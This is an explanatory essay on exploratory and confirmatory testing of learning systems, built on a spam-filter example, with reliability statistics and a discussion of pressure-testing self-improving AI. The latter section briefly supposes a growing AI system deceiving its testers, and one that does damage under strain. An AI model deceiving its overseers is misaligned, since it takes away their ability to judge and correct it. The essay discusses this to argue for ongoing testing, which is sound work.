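# Exploratory and Confirmatory Testing of Learning Systems, and the Case for Testing in Hard Conditions

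## Two purposes of testing, and what makes a learning system different

Confirmatory and exploratory testing are two ways to learn about a system by running it. A confirmatory test checks whether the system meets a requirement, or bears out a hypothesis, stated beforehand. In an exploratory test, the tester tries to learn how the system behaves and looks at each result before deciding what to try next. Software testers have argued about the difference since the 1980s, and statisticians draw a related distinction. Both distinctions are relevant to learning systems, which are programs, such as image classifiers and language models, whose behaviour comes largely from training on examples and not from rules a programmer wrote.

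Suppose the developer of an email spam filter has set two requirements: it must deliver every message from an address in the user's contacts, and it must stop at least 98 per cent of the spam in a standard collection. A written statement like this of what a system must and must not do, and under which conditions, is a specification. To check the second requirement, a tester runs the filter on the collection's 1,000 spam messages and checks whether it stops at least 980. People had already labelled those messages as spam, and their labels are the test oracle, meaning whatever determines whether an observed output is right or wrong. The test is confirmatory because the messages, the oracle and the pass mark all existed before the run.

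Another tester tests the same filter without a list. She sends herself a plumber's invoice, which arrives. She changes the currency, and it arrives again. She adds a line asking for payment by tonight, and the invoice goes to the spam folder. To check whether urgency alone caused this, she deletes the sum but keeps the urgent line, and the message arrives. She now suspects that the filter blocks urgency combined with a sum of money, which no requirement mentions, and she will base her fifth message on that suspicion. Using the result of one test to choose the next is steering, and it makes her test exploratory. Her oracle differs too. An invoice she has just invented has no label, so she relies on her own judgement that a plumber's bill is not spam.

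### How software testers came to the distinction

Cem Kaner, a testing engineer and manager, brought the term "exploratory testing" into print in his 1988 book *Testing Computer Software*. Its meaning was loose at first, and James Bach, the consultant who popularised the term with Kaner, lists "quick tests", "whatever comes to mind" and "guerrilla raids" as early descriptions in *History of Definitions of ET* (2015). According to *Exploratory Testing*, an essay from Bach's company, Satisfice, the word "exploratory" was inspired by the statistician John Tukey's "exploratory data analysis". Bach came to the subject after forming the impression, from practice rather than measurement, that testers who followed no explicit script were better at finding bugs than those who did.

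By 2003 Bach and Kaner were defining exploratory testing as "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution". The word "simultaneous" rules out the usual order of work, in which one person writes test cases from the specification and another runs them later.

Bach and Kaner had disagreed two years earlier about how much freedom the term implies. For Bach, testing was exploratory to the extent that the tester controlled the design of the tests while performing them and used what she learned to design better ones. Kaner added that nobody may require her to follow particular materials, or to produce materials that would let others repeat the tests or review them in detail. After two meetings in 2006 failed to reach unanimity, Kaner published a longer definition that still centres on the "personal freedom and responsibility of the individual tester". On that view, it is doubtful that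 a computer program can explore at all, and the Satisfice essay states that algorithms have no agency and only people test.

Elisabeth Hendrickson's 2013 account of exploratory testing leaves more room for automation. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) summarises it as four elements. Designing means finding interesting things to vary and interesting ways to vary them, as the tester did with the currency and the deadline. Executing means running each test as soon as it exists. Learning means discovering how the software operates, and steering means using that discovery to shape the next test. None of these obviously requires a human, and Zhu and Bayley go on to write all four as algorithms for testing classifiers. Steering is a more usable criterion than learning, because anyone can check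 from a log whether each test depended on the result of the one before, while whether a program "learns" in Bach's sense remains open to dispute.

Testers had several names for the other half of the pair, including scripted tests and checks. *More Agile Testing* (Gregory and Crispin, 2014) quotes Hendrickson's description of checks as tests that the software behaves as intended "under supported configurations and conditions", which leaves out many conditions the software may meet. *Test Better by Exploring* (Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2015) borrowed the word "confirmatory" from the philosophy of research, where exploratory work seeks new discoveries and confirmatory work tests existing theories. In their account, the documented expected results are hypotheses about how the system will work, and the tester follows the test cases accurately and compares the actual results with the expected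 ones. Their plainest example is the regression test, a fixed test that developers repeat after every change to see whether something that worked has broken.

Itkonen and colleagues advocate exploratory testing and criticize confirmatory testing, chiefly when people carry it out by hand. They see a problem in each transfer of the designer's knowledge: into a document, from the document to whoever runs the test, and from that person to whoever reads the report. A machine could also do the repetitive part faster. They still prefer confirmatory methods wherever people can say accurately what quality means and how to measure it.

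Zhu and Bayley distinguish the two kinds of testing in two ways. Confirmatory testing measures the software against a given specification, whereas exploratory testing treats it as an unknown object and runs experiments to discover its functions. Confirmatory testing also treats its test cases as independent of one another, whereas in exploratory testing the earlier cases guide the selection of later ones. The 1,000 spam messages can therefore run in any order or on ten machines at once, and the result is still a percentage of a defined set. The invoice tests can't be treated this way, because the tester chooses later messages based on earlier results. If she tries twenty variations on the message that failed and fifteen of them fail, she has learned a lot about one weakness but almost nothing about how often the filter loses real invoices.

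### The statisticians' version

In statistics, exploratory and confirmatory research differ in how they use data as well as in how they treat hypotheses. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, describe confirmatory research as starting with precise hypotheses and a plan of analysis, then testing the hypotheses on data other than those that suggested them, often data collected for the purpose. Exploratory research may use any data, and the researcher deliberately stays free to change course. A problem arises when a researcher finds a pattern, fits a theory to it and reports the theory as if it had come first, which is called HARKing, for "hypothesising after results are known". One remedy is preregistration, in which the researcher deposits a dated plan in a public registry before collecting or opening the data.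 According to Lange and colleagues, exploratory research is more sensitive to patterns that might exist, while confirmatory research is better at weeding out false positives.

Software testing has no settled counterpart to the statistician's rule about new data. A regression test repeats the same test by design. This does little harm with a conventional program, which does not adapt to the test, but a learning system may adapt. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, point out that items from public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) can end up in training data, and that repeated testing on one benchmark can lead developers to optimise for it instead of for the wider ability. A test can therefore be confirmatory in the software tester's sense, fixed and documented in advance, and still not meet the statistician's requirement for data that had no part in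 shaping the system.

Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position Paper* that most empirical machine learning research is presented as confirmatory when it should count as exploratory. A typical paper proposes a new method, compares it with older ones on several benchmark datasets and reports that it wins. This looks like a hypothesis test, but the researchers usually know their own method better than its rivals, and they choose the datasets, perhaps only a few. Herrmann and colleagues cite a comparison of survival prediction methods in which such choices could put any method, even a simple baseline, at almost any rank. More fundamentally, nobody has defined the population of datasets being sampled, so nobody can say how far the result extends.

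They ask researchers to label exploration honestly, to treat it as a contribution in its own right, and to add neutral comparisons and replications without exploring less. Their "most" is a judgement, supported by a long list of results that later studies failed to reproduce, not by a count. Lange and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, examined 115 biostatistics articles and take the same view of research on statistical methods.

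### Why the words do not match across fields

Researchers in AI evaluation use "exploratory" in another sense. Burden and colleagues collected more than 125 papers and sorted them into six paradigms, which they define as groups of studies with similar goals, methods and assumptions.

| Paradigm | What its papers mostly do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compare the performance of systems on standard tasks | 72 (57%) |
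| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system comes to behave as it does | 18 (14%) |
| Construct-oriented | Infer underlying abilities from responses, often with methods from psychology | 15 (12%) |
| Evals | Look for unsafe behaviour | 13 (10%) |
| TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) | Seek guarantees or bounds on behaviour | 10 (7.9%) |
| Real-world impact | Measure what changes when people use the system | 4 (3.2%) |

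A few papers count twice, and the collection aimed at variety, so the shares are only a rough guide to the field.

Researchers in the exploratory paradigm start from a hypothesis, often suggested by an anecdote, and design tasks to isolate the phenomenon and rule out other explanations. One of the survey's model cases is *The Reversal Curse*, about how language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A statistician might well call such a study confirmatory. The survey puts red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system behave badly, under Evals, although a red-teamer who adjusts each attempt based on the last is doing what Bach and Hendrickson describe.

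Burden and colleagues also record each evaluation's protocol, which is a better guide than the names of the survey's paradigms. Some protocols use a fixed set of tasks, or tasks that a program generates from a set distribution. In adaptive protocols, earlier responses determine the next task, and in interactive ones, a person guides the process in real time. Adaptive and interactive protocols both involve steering, whichever paradigm a paper is listed under.

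### Why learned behaviour is only partly specified

In a conventional program, somebody wrote each rule with at least some intention for it. The developer of a learned spam filter instead supplies examples and a training procedure, and training determines the line between spam and invoices. Zhu and Bayley observe that the borders between a machine-learned classifier's categories are often unknown. They agree with the tester James Whittaker that exploratory testing suits software without a precise specification, and they include machine-learning applications in that group.

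Only part of the filter's task lacks an exact specification. The rule about contacts is as exact as any rule in ordinary software, and a confirmatory test suits it well. The rest of the task is to stop unwanted mail and deliver wanted mail, and nobody has written down what that means for every message.

Itkonen and colleagues argue that exploration does more than make up for careless work on requirements, and that a better specification could not replace it. Much of what people need to judge quality is tacit knowledge, which they can apply but cannot easily state, and putting all of it into words is very expensive or impossible. The argument is stronger for learned systems, because a developer who could write out the complete rule for recognising spam would have little reason to train a filter.

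### Fixed systems and continuing learners

A fixed system is a trained system whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and memory no longer change. A continuing learner changes in use or through later rounds of training. A spam filter that the developer trains once and ships is a fixed system, but it is a continuing learner if it retrains every night on whatever its users marked as junk that day. A language model with frozen parameters is also a continuing learner if it keeps notes from one conversation to the next, because its memory changes.

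Ordinary software also changes. The Satisfice essay remarks that physicists don't worry about having to regression-test physical laws in case somebody altered them the previous night, but testers do face this problem. A programmer normally decides to make a change to ordinary software, whereas a continuing learner can change through use. The tester's finding about urgent invoices may no longer be true a day later because the system has learned from several hundred strangers tidying their inboxes.

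In the 2008 workshop paper *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, Laird, Wray and colleagues separate three sources of behaviour: the system's fixed structure, the content its designers put in, and the content it learns from experience. They warn that evaluators often find it hard to tell which of the three produced a given behaviour. An evaluator can run many variations of a scenario that lasts seconds or minutes. Runs that last weeks or months are too long for that, and behaviour in them depends increasingly on the system's experience. A result for a system that keeps learning is therefore incomplete without some account of what the system had experienced before the test.

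### Hard contexts

The operating distribution is the mix of situations that a system meets in real use, each with its frequency. A hard context is a condition in which failure is more likely or more informative than usual, and a sample from the operating distribution may contain very few. If one message in 10,000 has some awkward feature, a random sample of 1,000 messages has roughly one chance in ten of including even a single example. Testers who want to know about such cases generally have to look for them or make them. The reasons for the difficulty vary:

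- The condition is rare, like a genuine letter in a language that hardly any of the filter's users read.
- It is extreme: a message with four hundred attachments, say.
- It is new to the system, because the bank or the swindle in question did not exist when training ended.
- It is adversarial. A spammer keeps altering a message until it gets through.
- It is full of conflicting demands. A thief takes over a friend's account and sends spam from it, so that one requirement calls for delivery and the other for blocking.

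The oracle also fails in the last case, because the specification gives two answers. Laird and colleagues list properties of the environment and the task that an experimenter could vary to produce conditions like these, including how much the system can perceive, how fast the environment changes on its own, and how many goals depend on one another. They add that these properties are often harder to vary systematically than the parts of the system. A test's difficulty is separate from its purpose. For example, a fixed list of 200 messages from stolen accounts, with agreed answers, is a confirmatory test in a hard context.

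### A matter of degree

Few real tests are purely exploratory or purely confirmatory. Kaner (2008) placed most actual testing somewhere between pure exploration and perfect scripting, and Herrmann and colleagues likewise describe research as a continuum. By 2015 Bach had dropped "exploratory testing" as a special term, arguing that all testing explores to some degree. Dropping the term goes too far, because tests differ greatly in how much they explore, and this affects what their results can support. The tester's intention matters as well as the procedure. In *all testing is not confirmatory* (DevelopSense, 2010), the tester Michael Bolton argues that applying an oracle can be confirmatory only when the tester starts from the hypothesis that the product works.

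One test can also serve both purposes. Suppose the filter stops 985 of the 1,000 spam messages and passes. The tester then reads the fifteen it missed and notices that twelve are in Portuguese. The run has confirmed one requirement and suggested a new hypothesis, that the filter is worse at catching Portuguese spam. The same run cannot confirm that hypothesis, so she needs to test the filter on Portuguese spam from outside the collection, with a pass mark she sets beforehand.

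## Theory: what a passed test shows, and for how long

Suppose the spam filter's developer takes 3,000 messages at random from real users' mail, and the filter handles every one correctly. It may still fail on the next message. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, point out that only testing every input can prove a program free of faults. They add that testers often infer future reliability from a finite series of results in an arbitrary way. If the tests are a fair sample of use, a short calculation is a better way to make that inference.

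### The rule of three

Let q be the system's failure rate, the probability that it fails on one input from the operating distribution. It passes a single test with probability 1 − q. If the tests are independent, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − q)^n, which is how Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, define a program's reliability over n uses. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n passes, set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for q:

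(1 − q)^n = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, named for −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. After 3,000 clean passes, the developer can put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because a true rate of 0.1 per cent or more would produce a clean run of that length at most one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below 0.1 per cent is a different quantity, which also depends on how good the filter seemed before testing. A single failure in n trials raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

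Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. If each mile counts as one test, a developer's cars must drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

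The test is also hard to pass. Cars as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, so they would have only a 5 per cent chance of causing none. Even cars ten times safer would have about a one in four chance of causing at least one death and failing.

All these figures depend on four conditions. The tests must come from the operating distribution, so 275 million miles in dry weather would show little about snow. They must be independent, so a hundred near-copies of one message count for little more than one. Someone must notice every failure. The system must also stay the same throughout, which is unlikely for a car's software over twelve years. Frankl and colleagues add that developers need considerable effort to get even a rough picture of the operating distribution.

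### Moving the tests into a hard context

Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from a friend's stolen account, and the filter mishandles 1 per cent of these messages and no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. At a mail provider that handles ten million messages a day, the filter would make a hundred mistakes a day.

A random sample of 3,000 messages will probably not reveal the problem. It contains about three messages from stolen accounts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure, so the chance of seeing any failure is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^3000, or about 3 per cent. If the tester instead tests 300 messages from stolen accounts, the chance of seeing a failure is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. Random sampling would need roughly 300,000 messages to match that.

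The tester can still estimate the overall rate. In her 300 messages she expects about three failures, which gives a failure rate of 1 per cent within the hard context. Multiplying by the context's share of use gives 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, as before. She has to get that share from another source, such as the provider's records, and any error in it makes her estimate wrong by the same factor. If stolen accounts actually send 1 per cent of the mail, her estimate is ten times too low. Her 300 messages must also be typical of mail from stolen accounts, not the hardest examples she could think of.

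The same method works for any sample in which the tester knows the probability that she would choose each input. She multiplies each result by the input's frequency in use and divides by that probability. If she chooses each message on a hunch about the last one, she has no known probability to divide by, so she can't estimate a failure rate from the failures she finds.

Now suppose that all 300 messages pass. By the rule of three, the failure rate within the context is below 1 per cent, so the context adds less than 0.001 percentage points to the overall rate. The other 99.9 per cent of the mail remains untested. If 3,000 ordinary messages also pass, the failure rate for ordinary mail is below 0.1 per cent, and the overall bound is about 0.101 per cent. (Each bound has 95 per cent confidence, so the two together have at least 90 per cent.) The tests in the hard context had an excellent chance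 of exposing the fault, but they contribute almost nothing to the overall bound.

### Fault-seeking and operational testing

The stolen-account example favours targeted testing partly because the tester already knew where to look. Software engineers have long argued about how well targeted testing works when she has to guess. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) studied partition testing, in which the tester divides the possible inputs by some rule and tests within each part. They compared it with random sampling that ignores the divisions and found that dividing the inputs is of little value, a result they call counterintuitive. They found that it does help when the tester draws the parts narrowly around failures she expects and those failures are likely to occur. They concluded that partition testing as usually practised has little value for gaining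 confidence from tests that pass.

*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), from Bell Labs, defends partition testing and calls some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency incorrect. Frankl and colleagues, reviewing the same debate, describe random testing as a surprisingly good competitor that is seldom better. They also think both sides measured the wrong thing. Most earlier studies compared the chances of finding at least one failure, but a developer who tests to improve a program wants to know how often it will fail after the repairs.

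Frankl and colleagues call tests from the operating distribution operational testing, and they call tests designed to provoke failures debug testing, which is fault-seeking under another name. They avoid the word "fault", because two programmers may repair the same failure in different ways, and speak instead of a failure region, a set of inputs that one repair puts right. Each region has a failure rate q, the chance that a random input from real use falls in it, and a detection rate d, the chance that one fault-seeking test does. A region survives T fault-seeking tests with probability (1 − d)^T. If the developer repairs every region that a test hits, the expected failure rate afterwards is:

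- after fault-seeking tests, the sum over all regions of q(1 − d)^T
- after operational tests, the sum over all regions of q(1 − q)^T

With only one region, fault-seeking is better exactly when d is greater than q. If the two kinds of test take different amounts of effort, the tester compares d times the number of fault-seeking tests she can run with q times the number of operational tests she could run for the same effort. For stolen accounts d is 0.01 and q is 0.00001, so a targeted test is worth running even if it takes several hundred times the effort of a random one. But the extra effort can matter. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* models an ideal systematic technique that needs just one input from each part of the program's input space where an error might lie. The technique becomes less efficient as analysing the program takes more effort, and at some point random testing may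 become more efficient.

When a program has many failure regions, fault-seeking tests can find many of them but improve reliability very little. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare". Suppose a program has one large failure region, which causes one failure per 1,000 uses, and a hundred tiny ones, each of which causes one failure per ten million uses. Suppose also that a fault-seeking test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting any given region, large or small. After 1,000 tests, the fault-seeking tester has found nearly ten regions on average, but she has probably missed the large one. Fixing the faults she found lowers her program's expected failure rate only from 0.101 to about 0.091 per cent. After the same number of tests, the operational tester has found fewer than one region on average, but her program's expected failure rate falls to about 0.038 per cent because she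 has probably found the large region.

Frankl and colleagues also worked through a case in which the tester has good intuition. Their program has one large region that fails in 1 per cent of uses and five small ones that each fail in 0.1 per cent. The developer wants to cut the total failure rate from 1.5 per cent to 1 per cent or less. Each tester has six tests. The fault-seeking tester uses one on each region, with a 1 per cent chance of hitting the large one.

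| Testing method | Chance of finding any failure region | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Fault-seeking, certain to hit each small region | 100% | 100% |
| Fault-seeking, 70% chance for each small region | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Fault-seeking, 50% chance for each small region | 96.9% | 4.1% |
| Fault-seeking, certain for four small regions, 1% for the fifth | 100% | 2.0% |

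A tester who is right half the time about each small region is very likely to find something, but she is less likely than the operational tester to reach the target. Her program is still slightly better on average, with an expected failure rate of 1.24 per cent compared with 1.44 per cent for the operational tester's. Which method is better depends on whether the developer cares about the average failure rate or about reaching the target.

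Which method is better also depends on how long the testing goes on. In another example with twenty regions, the fault-seeking tester is very good at finding the largest but rarely finds the others. She is ahead after 400 tests. The operational tester catches up at about 1,318, and after 10,000 tests has reduced the failure rate to 0.07 per cent, while the fault-seeking tester is still at 0.19 per cent. A developer could therefore switch methods partway. Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013) pursued a combination of the two in *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*.

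For a system that already fails very rarely, random tests almost never produce a failure to repair. Only fault-seeking then has some hope of improving the system further, but as Frankl and colleagues stress, it can't demonstrate how reliable the resulting system is. They also rank failures by frequency alone, ignoring severity. A tester looking for disasters can run the same comparison on disastrous failures only, and a failure that occurs once in ten million uses may then be the one to look for.

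Two of their assumptions fit exploratory testing of learning systems badly. First, they assume that tests are independent, and they acknowledge that a tester who chooses new tests based on earlier ones breaks this assumption. Choosing tests this way might lead her to the large failure region sooner, or it might keep her busy with variations on a small one. Second, they assume that every repair removes its failure region and breaks nothing else. A programmer can at least aim for that by editing one rule, but a developer who retrains a filter on the messages it got wrong doesn't have that control over what else changes.

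### Are tests near a system's limits the most informative?

Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, claim that testing around the limits of what a system can do is "likely most informative". They state this in one sentence and don't derive it, but a standard result from the theory of examinations can be used to check it.

In item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams, each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates weaker candidates from stronger ones. A candidate of ability θ answers correctly with probability

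P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A question is informative if a small difference in ability makes a clear difference to the result. The probability of a correct answer rises with ability at the rate aP(1 − P). Chance also affects the result, and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is P(1 − P). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the item information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

For a given a, the information is greatest when P is one half. With a = 1, a question that the candidate gets right half the time carries information of 0.25. This falls to 0.09 at 90 per cent and about 0.01 at 99 per cent, so it takes around 25 questions at 99 per cent to measure ability as precisely as one at 50 per cent. Very hard questions are just as uninformative as very easy ones. If "limits" means tasks on which the system succeeds about half the time, Bieger and colleagues are right about measuring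 ability.

A question at the limit of a candidate's ability is not always the most informative, because discrimination (a) matters too. A question with a = 2 that the candidate gets right 90 per cent of the time provides 0.36 units of information, compared with 0.25 for a question with a = 1 at the limit. Bieger and colleagues partly anticipate this when they say that an informative task should allow several behaviours that differ according to the property under study. A puzzle that is hard because its wording is confusing may be exactly at a system's limit and still measure little.

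The tester also has to find the limit, and she needs some results to do that. Adaptive exams start with a question of medium difficulty, then give a harder one after a correct answer and an easier one after a mistake. The answers steer the exam under fixed rules, and each candidate needs far fewer questions than if everyone had to answer all of them.

Finding rare disasters is a different problem from measuring ability. In the stolen-account example, the filter succeeds 99 per cent of the time, so by the formula each of those 300 messages gives almost no information about its ability. Together, however, they have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault. The most informative messages by the formula would be borderline newsletters that the filter classifies correctly half the time, but the tester could send thousands of them without learning anything about stolen accounts.

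The formula also depends on a single scale of difficulty. The plumber's urgent invoice was an easy message that most people would immediately recognise as genuine. Bieger and colleagues mention image classifiers that approach human performance yet fail on nonsense pictures or on images that differ slightly from their training data. On a single scale, such a mistake counts as bad luck on an easy question, but a tester looking for disasters should treat it as the kind of failure the test is meant to find.

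Bieger and colleagues' proposals for measuring robustness come closer to that second purpose. They suggest adding noise, distractions or delays step by step and plotting how performance falls. The tester then looks for where and how the system breaks down, which may matter more than its average performance. Under strain, a system that stops and asks for help may get the same zero score as one that carries on and does damage.

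### Why a discovery needs new data

A tester who checks enough groups of results for weak spots will probably find some that don't exist. Suppose she sorts the results of a large test run into twenty groups, by language, length, type of sender and so on, and the filter is equally good at all of them. She checks each group for a weakness with a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the groups are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent.

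Suppose the alarm goes off for Portuguese mail. If she now tests the hypothesis "the filter is worse at Portuguese" on the same messages, it will pass, because she formed it from those results. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false, and here the result would be the same either way. If the filter were no worse at Portuguese, a test on new Portuguese messages would set off the alarm only 5 per cent of the time, so a second alarm would be evidence of a real weakness.

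The rule of three fails for the same reason when a developer repairs a system and then repeats the tests that led to the repair. Suppose the filter mishandles three of the 300 stolen-account messages, and the developer retrains it until it passes all 300. He can't claim the rule's upper bound of 1 per cent (three divided by 300), because he would have kept retraining until the filter passed, whatever its true failure rate. He needs to test it on 300 new messages from stolen accounts.

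Choosing between versions has a similar effect. A filter that fails 3 per cent of the time has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 independent tests. If a developer runs the same 100 tests on twenty such filters whose mistakes are unrelated, there is about a 62 per cent chance that at least one will pass them all. The developer can fairly choose that filter for release, but its perfect score is no longer good evidence of its failure rate.

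Some discoveries need no second sample. One blocked genuine invoice is enough to show that the filter sometimes blocks genuine invoices. Claims about how often this happens, or why, need new data, some of which can come from exploration. If the tester in the invoice example writes down what she expects before sending her fifth message, the result is new evidence about her suspicion. But if she revises her suspicion after every surprise, it will always fit the results so far, and she will need a separate sample to test the final version. The simplest precaution is to set aside part of the data before exploring and not look at it until that test.

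### What remains of a result after an update

Even a well-run confirmatory test covers only one version of a system. If the filter passes a test on 3,000 random messages on Monday and retrains overnight, part of Monday's result still applies to the new version, but only under some conditions.

Suppose the system is deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, and that neither the requirements nor the mix of inputs has changed. If an input produces the same output as before, the verdict on it is the same as before. So every input on which the new version fails is either one on which the old version also failed, or one whose output has changed. Therefore

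new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of inputs whose output changed

If Monday's bound was 0.1 per cent and the update changed 2 per cent of the outputs, the new bound is 2.1 per cent. This is the worst case, in which every changed output went from right to wrong. The update may instead have corrected mistakes, but we can't tell from the earlier test.

The share of changed outputs is easy to measure because it needs no oracle. The developer runs both versions on a large random sample of mail and counts how often they disagree, without judging which is right. He can then treat the changed outputs as a hard context and concentrate his testing there. If people check 300 random messages from the changed 2 per cent and find no mistakes, the rule of three puts the failure rate among changed outputs below 1 per cent. The update then adds at most 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02 per cent, and the bound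 on the new version's failure rate falls from 2.1 to 0.12 per cent. This figure again combines two 95 per cent bounds, and the measured share of changed outputs also has some error.

For a continuing learner, adding up the bound night by night soon makes it useless, since at 2 per cent a night it reaches 100 per cent after fifty nights. Comparing the latest version directly with the tested version is better, because later updates may reverse earlier ones. Experimenters have to measure how much behaviour changes after further training.

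The conditions exclude many real systems. A language model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same question differently even without an update, and two differently worded answers may both be correct. For such a system, it is more useful to compare verdicts on the answers, which again requires an oracle. New requirements can make an old output wrong. The mix of inputs may also change, as it does when spammers adapt to a filter. If the inputs that became more common gained a total of 1 percentage point of use, the bound rises by at most 1 further percentage point.

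Memory is another difficulty. Frankl and colleagues assume that a program's answer to one input doesn't depend on earlier inputs. For programs that don't meet this assumption, they suggest treating a whole sequence of inputs, starting from a standard reset, as a single input. Each conversation with a chatbot that forgets everything between conversations would then be one test. A system that learns for years without a reset has only one sequence, which is still in progress.

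The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States draws a similar conclusion about autonomous systems that may modify their own logic after entering service. It argues that the normal sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests can't cover every situation where such a system might have to make a decision, so developers and commanders need another basis for trusting the system.

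### Repeated pressure tests or proof

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposes making testing a permanent part of a system's development. The paper is about hypothetical systems of broad intelligence that keep improving themselves. Many researchers had looked to formal proof for assurance about such systems. The usual example is Schmidhuber's own earlier Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the change is beneficial.

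Steunebrink and colleagues make three objections to relying on proof. First, a proof holds only under its assumptions, and any description of the real world will be incomplete, so the system's behaviour is undefined as soon as it encounters something the designers didn't foresee. Second, a theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies, roughly, that a consistent formal system that can express arithmetic can't establish in general that whatever it proves is true. A program that reasons within such a system therefore can't fully prove that a successor reasoning in the same way is trustworthy, and the assurance weakens from one generation to the next. Researchers were working on ways around this. Third, someone has to find changes worth proving, and in practice the search may take far too much computation.

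Their alternative is experience-based AI. The system's knowledge consists of very small pieces, which they call granules, and it learns by adding, deleting and compressing them. A new granule starts with very low confidence and may at first only make predictions. If those predictions turn out well, it gains influence over the system's actions. Otherwise the system eventually deletes it. Each change is small and reversible, and the system keeps or undoes it based on experience rather than on an advance proof that it is safe.

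People still have to check what the system is turning into, so Steunebrink and colleagues sketch a test theory. A test has five parts: requirements that define a task, an agent to attempt it, pressure, a stakeholder who judges the performance, and consequences. Pressure means the agent has to work close to breaking both the rules of the task and its long-term rules, such as not harming people, so that the stakeholder can see which it puts first. Early tests take place where failure does little harm. After a test, the stakeholder may deploy the system, send it back for more teaching, scrap it, or decide that the requirements were wrong.

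The tester gradually increases interference, by adding noise or withholding resources, and watches whether the agent's performance declines slowly or collapses. A sudden collapse is less dangerous if the agent recognises the interference and reports falling confidence beforehand. These tests must be repeated while the system is growing, and before it is powerful enough to deceive its testers. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a set of slides for a safety workshop, Steunebrink (2017) asks for "many pressure tests over time". He also rejects a draft principle that a self-modifying system must keep the "verifiable safety of the full new system", calling the principle "wrong and unsafe".

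The proposal has merit under the update bound because a small change normally alters few outputs, so each one should invalidate little of what earlier tests established. But Steunebrink and colleagues expect changes to be numerous and frequent, and a thousand changes that each alter 0.01 per cent of the outputs may together alter 10 per cent. A granule's record also has the same limits as any run of passes. After 300 good predictions, the granule may still be wrong 1 per cent of the time, and if all 300 came from ordinary situations, they don't show how it performs in a hard context. Pressure tests are meant to show this, but they can do so only for pressures that someone thought of applying.

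The 2016 paper reports no experiments with such a system, though it cites an existing program, AERA, as a proof of concept. Its argument that the design will improve itself safely depends on the assumption that the world is "not too deceptive and adversarial".

Advocates of proof can answer that no number of passed tests covers every case. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model an agent that can rewrite its own goals. They prove that this ability is harmless if the agent foresees the consequences of rewriting itself and judges the future by its current goals. Every optimal course of action then leaves the goals essentially intact, whereas an earlier result had shown only that at least one optimal course does. Everitt and colleagues consider their result more relevant to safety because it shows that things can't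 go wrong, while the earlier one showed that they can go right. A run of passed tests, however long, is closer to the earlier result because it doesn't rule out failure in untested cases.

The guarantee holds for the agent in the model, but a real agent with limited computing power may not choose optimally. Steunebrink and colleagues also note that the goals may be flawed. If they are, proving that a system will keep its original goals also proves that it will keep the flaw. A stakeholder who watches the system under pressure has some chance of noticing the flaw and changing the requirements.

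The two approaches are compatible. Proof suits parts that are small, fixed and exactly specified, and experience-based AI has one such part, a controller that selects actions by a fixed procedure and that the system can't modify. Steunebrink and colleagues accept that parts of an implementation may be open to formal verification. *About Understanding and Values* presents Steunebrink's approach as running in parallel to formal methods, and his later work moves closer to them. In the 2016 design, the system did not reason about its own modifications, but Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) treat the ability to determine whether a desired property can be preserved as a key requirement, with "obvious implications for safety and alignment".

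## Experiments with human testers

In the calculations above, a fault-seeking tester's success depended on how accurately she guessed where the failures were. Psychologists and software engineers have studied how people choose tests for such guesses. Most people prefer tests that should succeed if their current belief is right, which researchers often call confirmation bias. Choosing tests this way can stop a tester from ever finding out that she is wrong, but it is sometimes sensible.

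### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They tried to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule.

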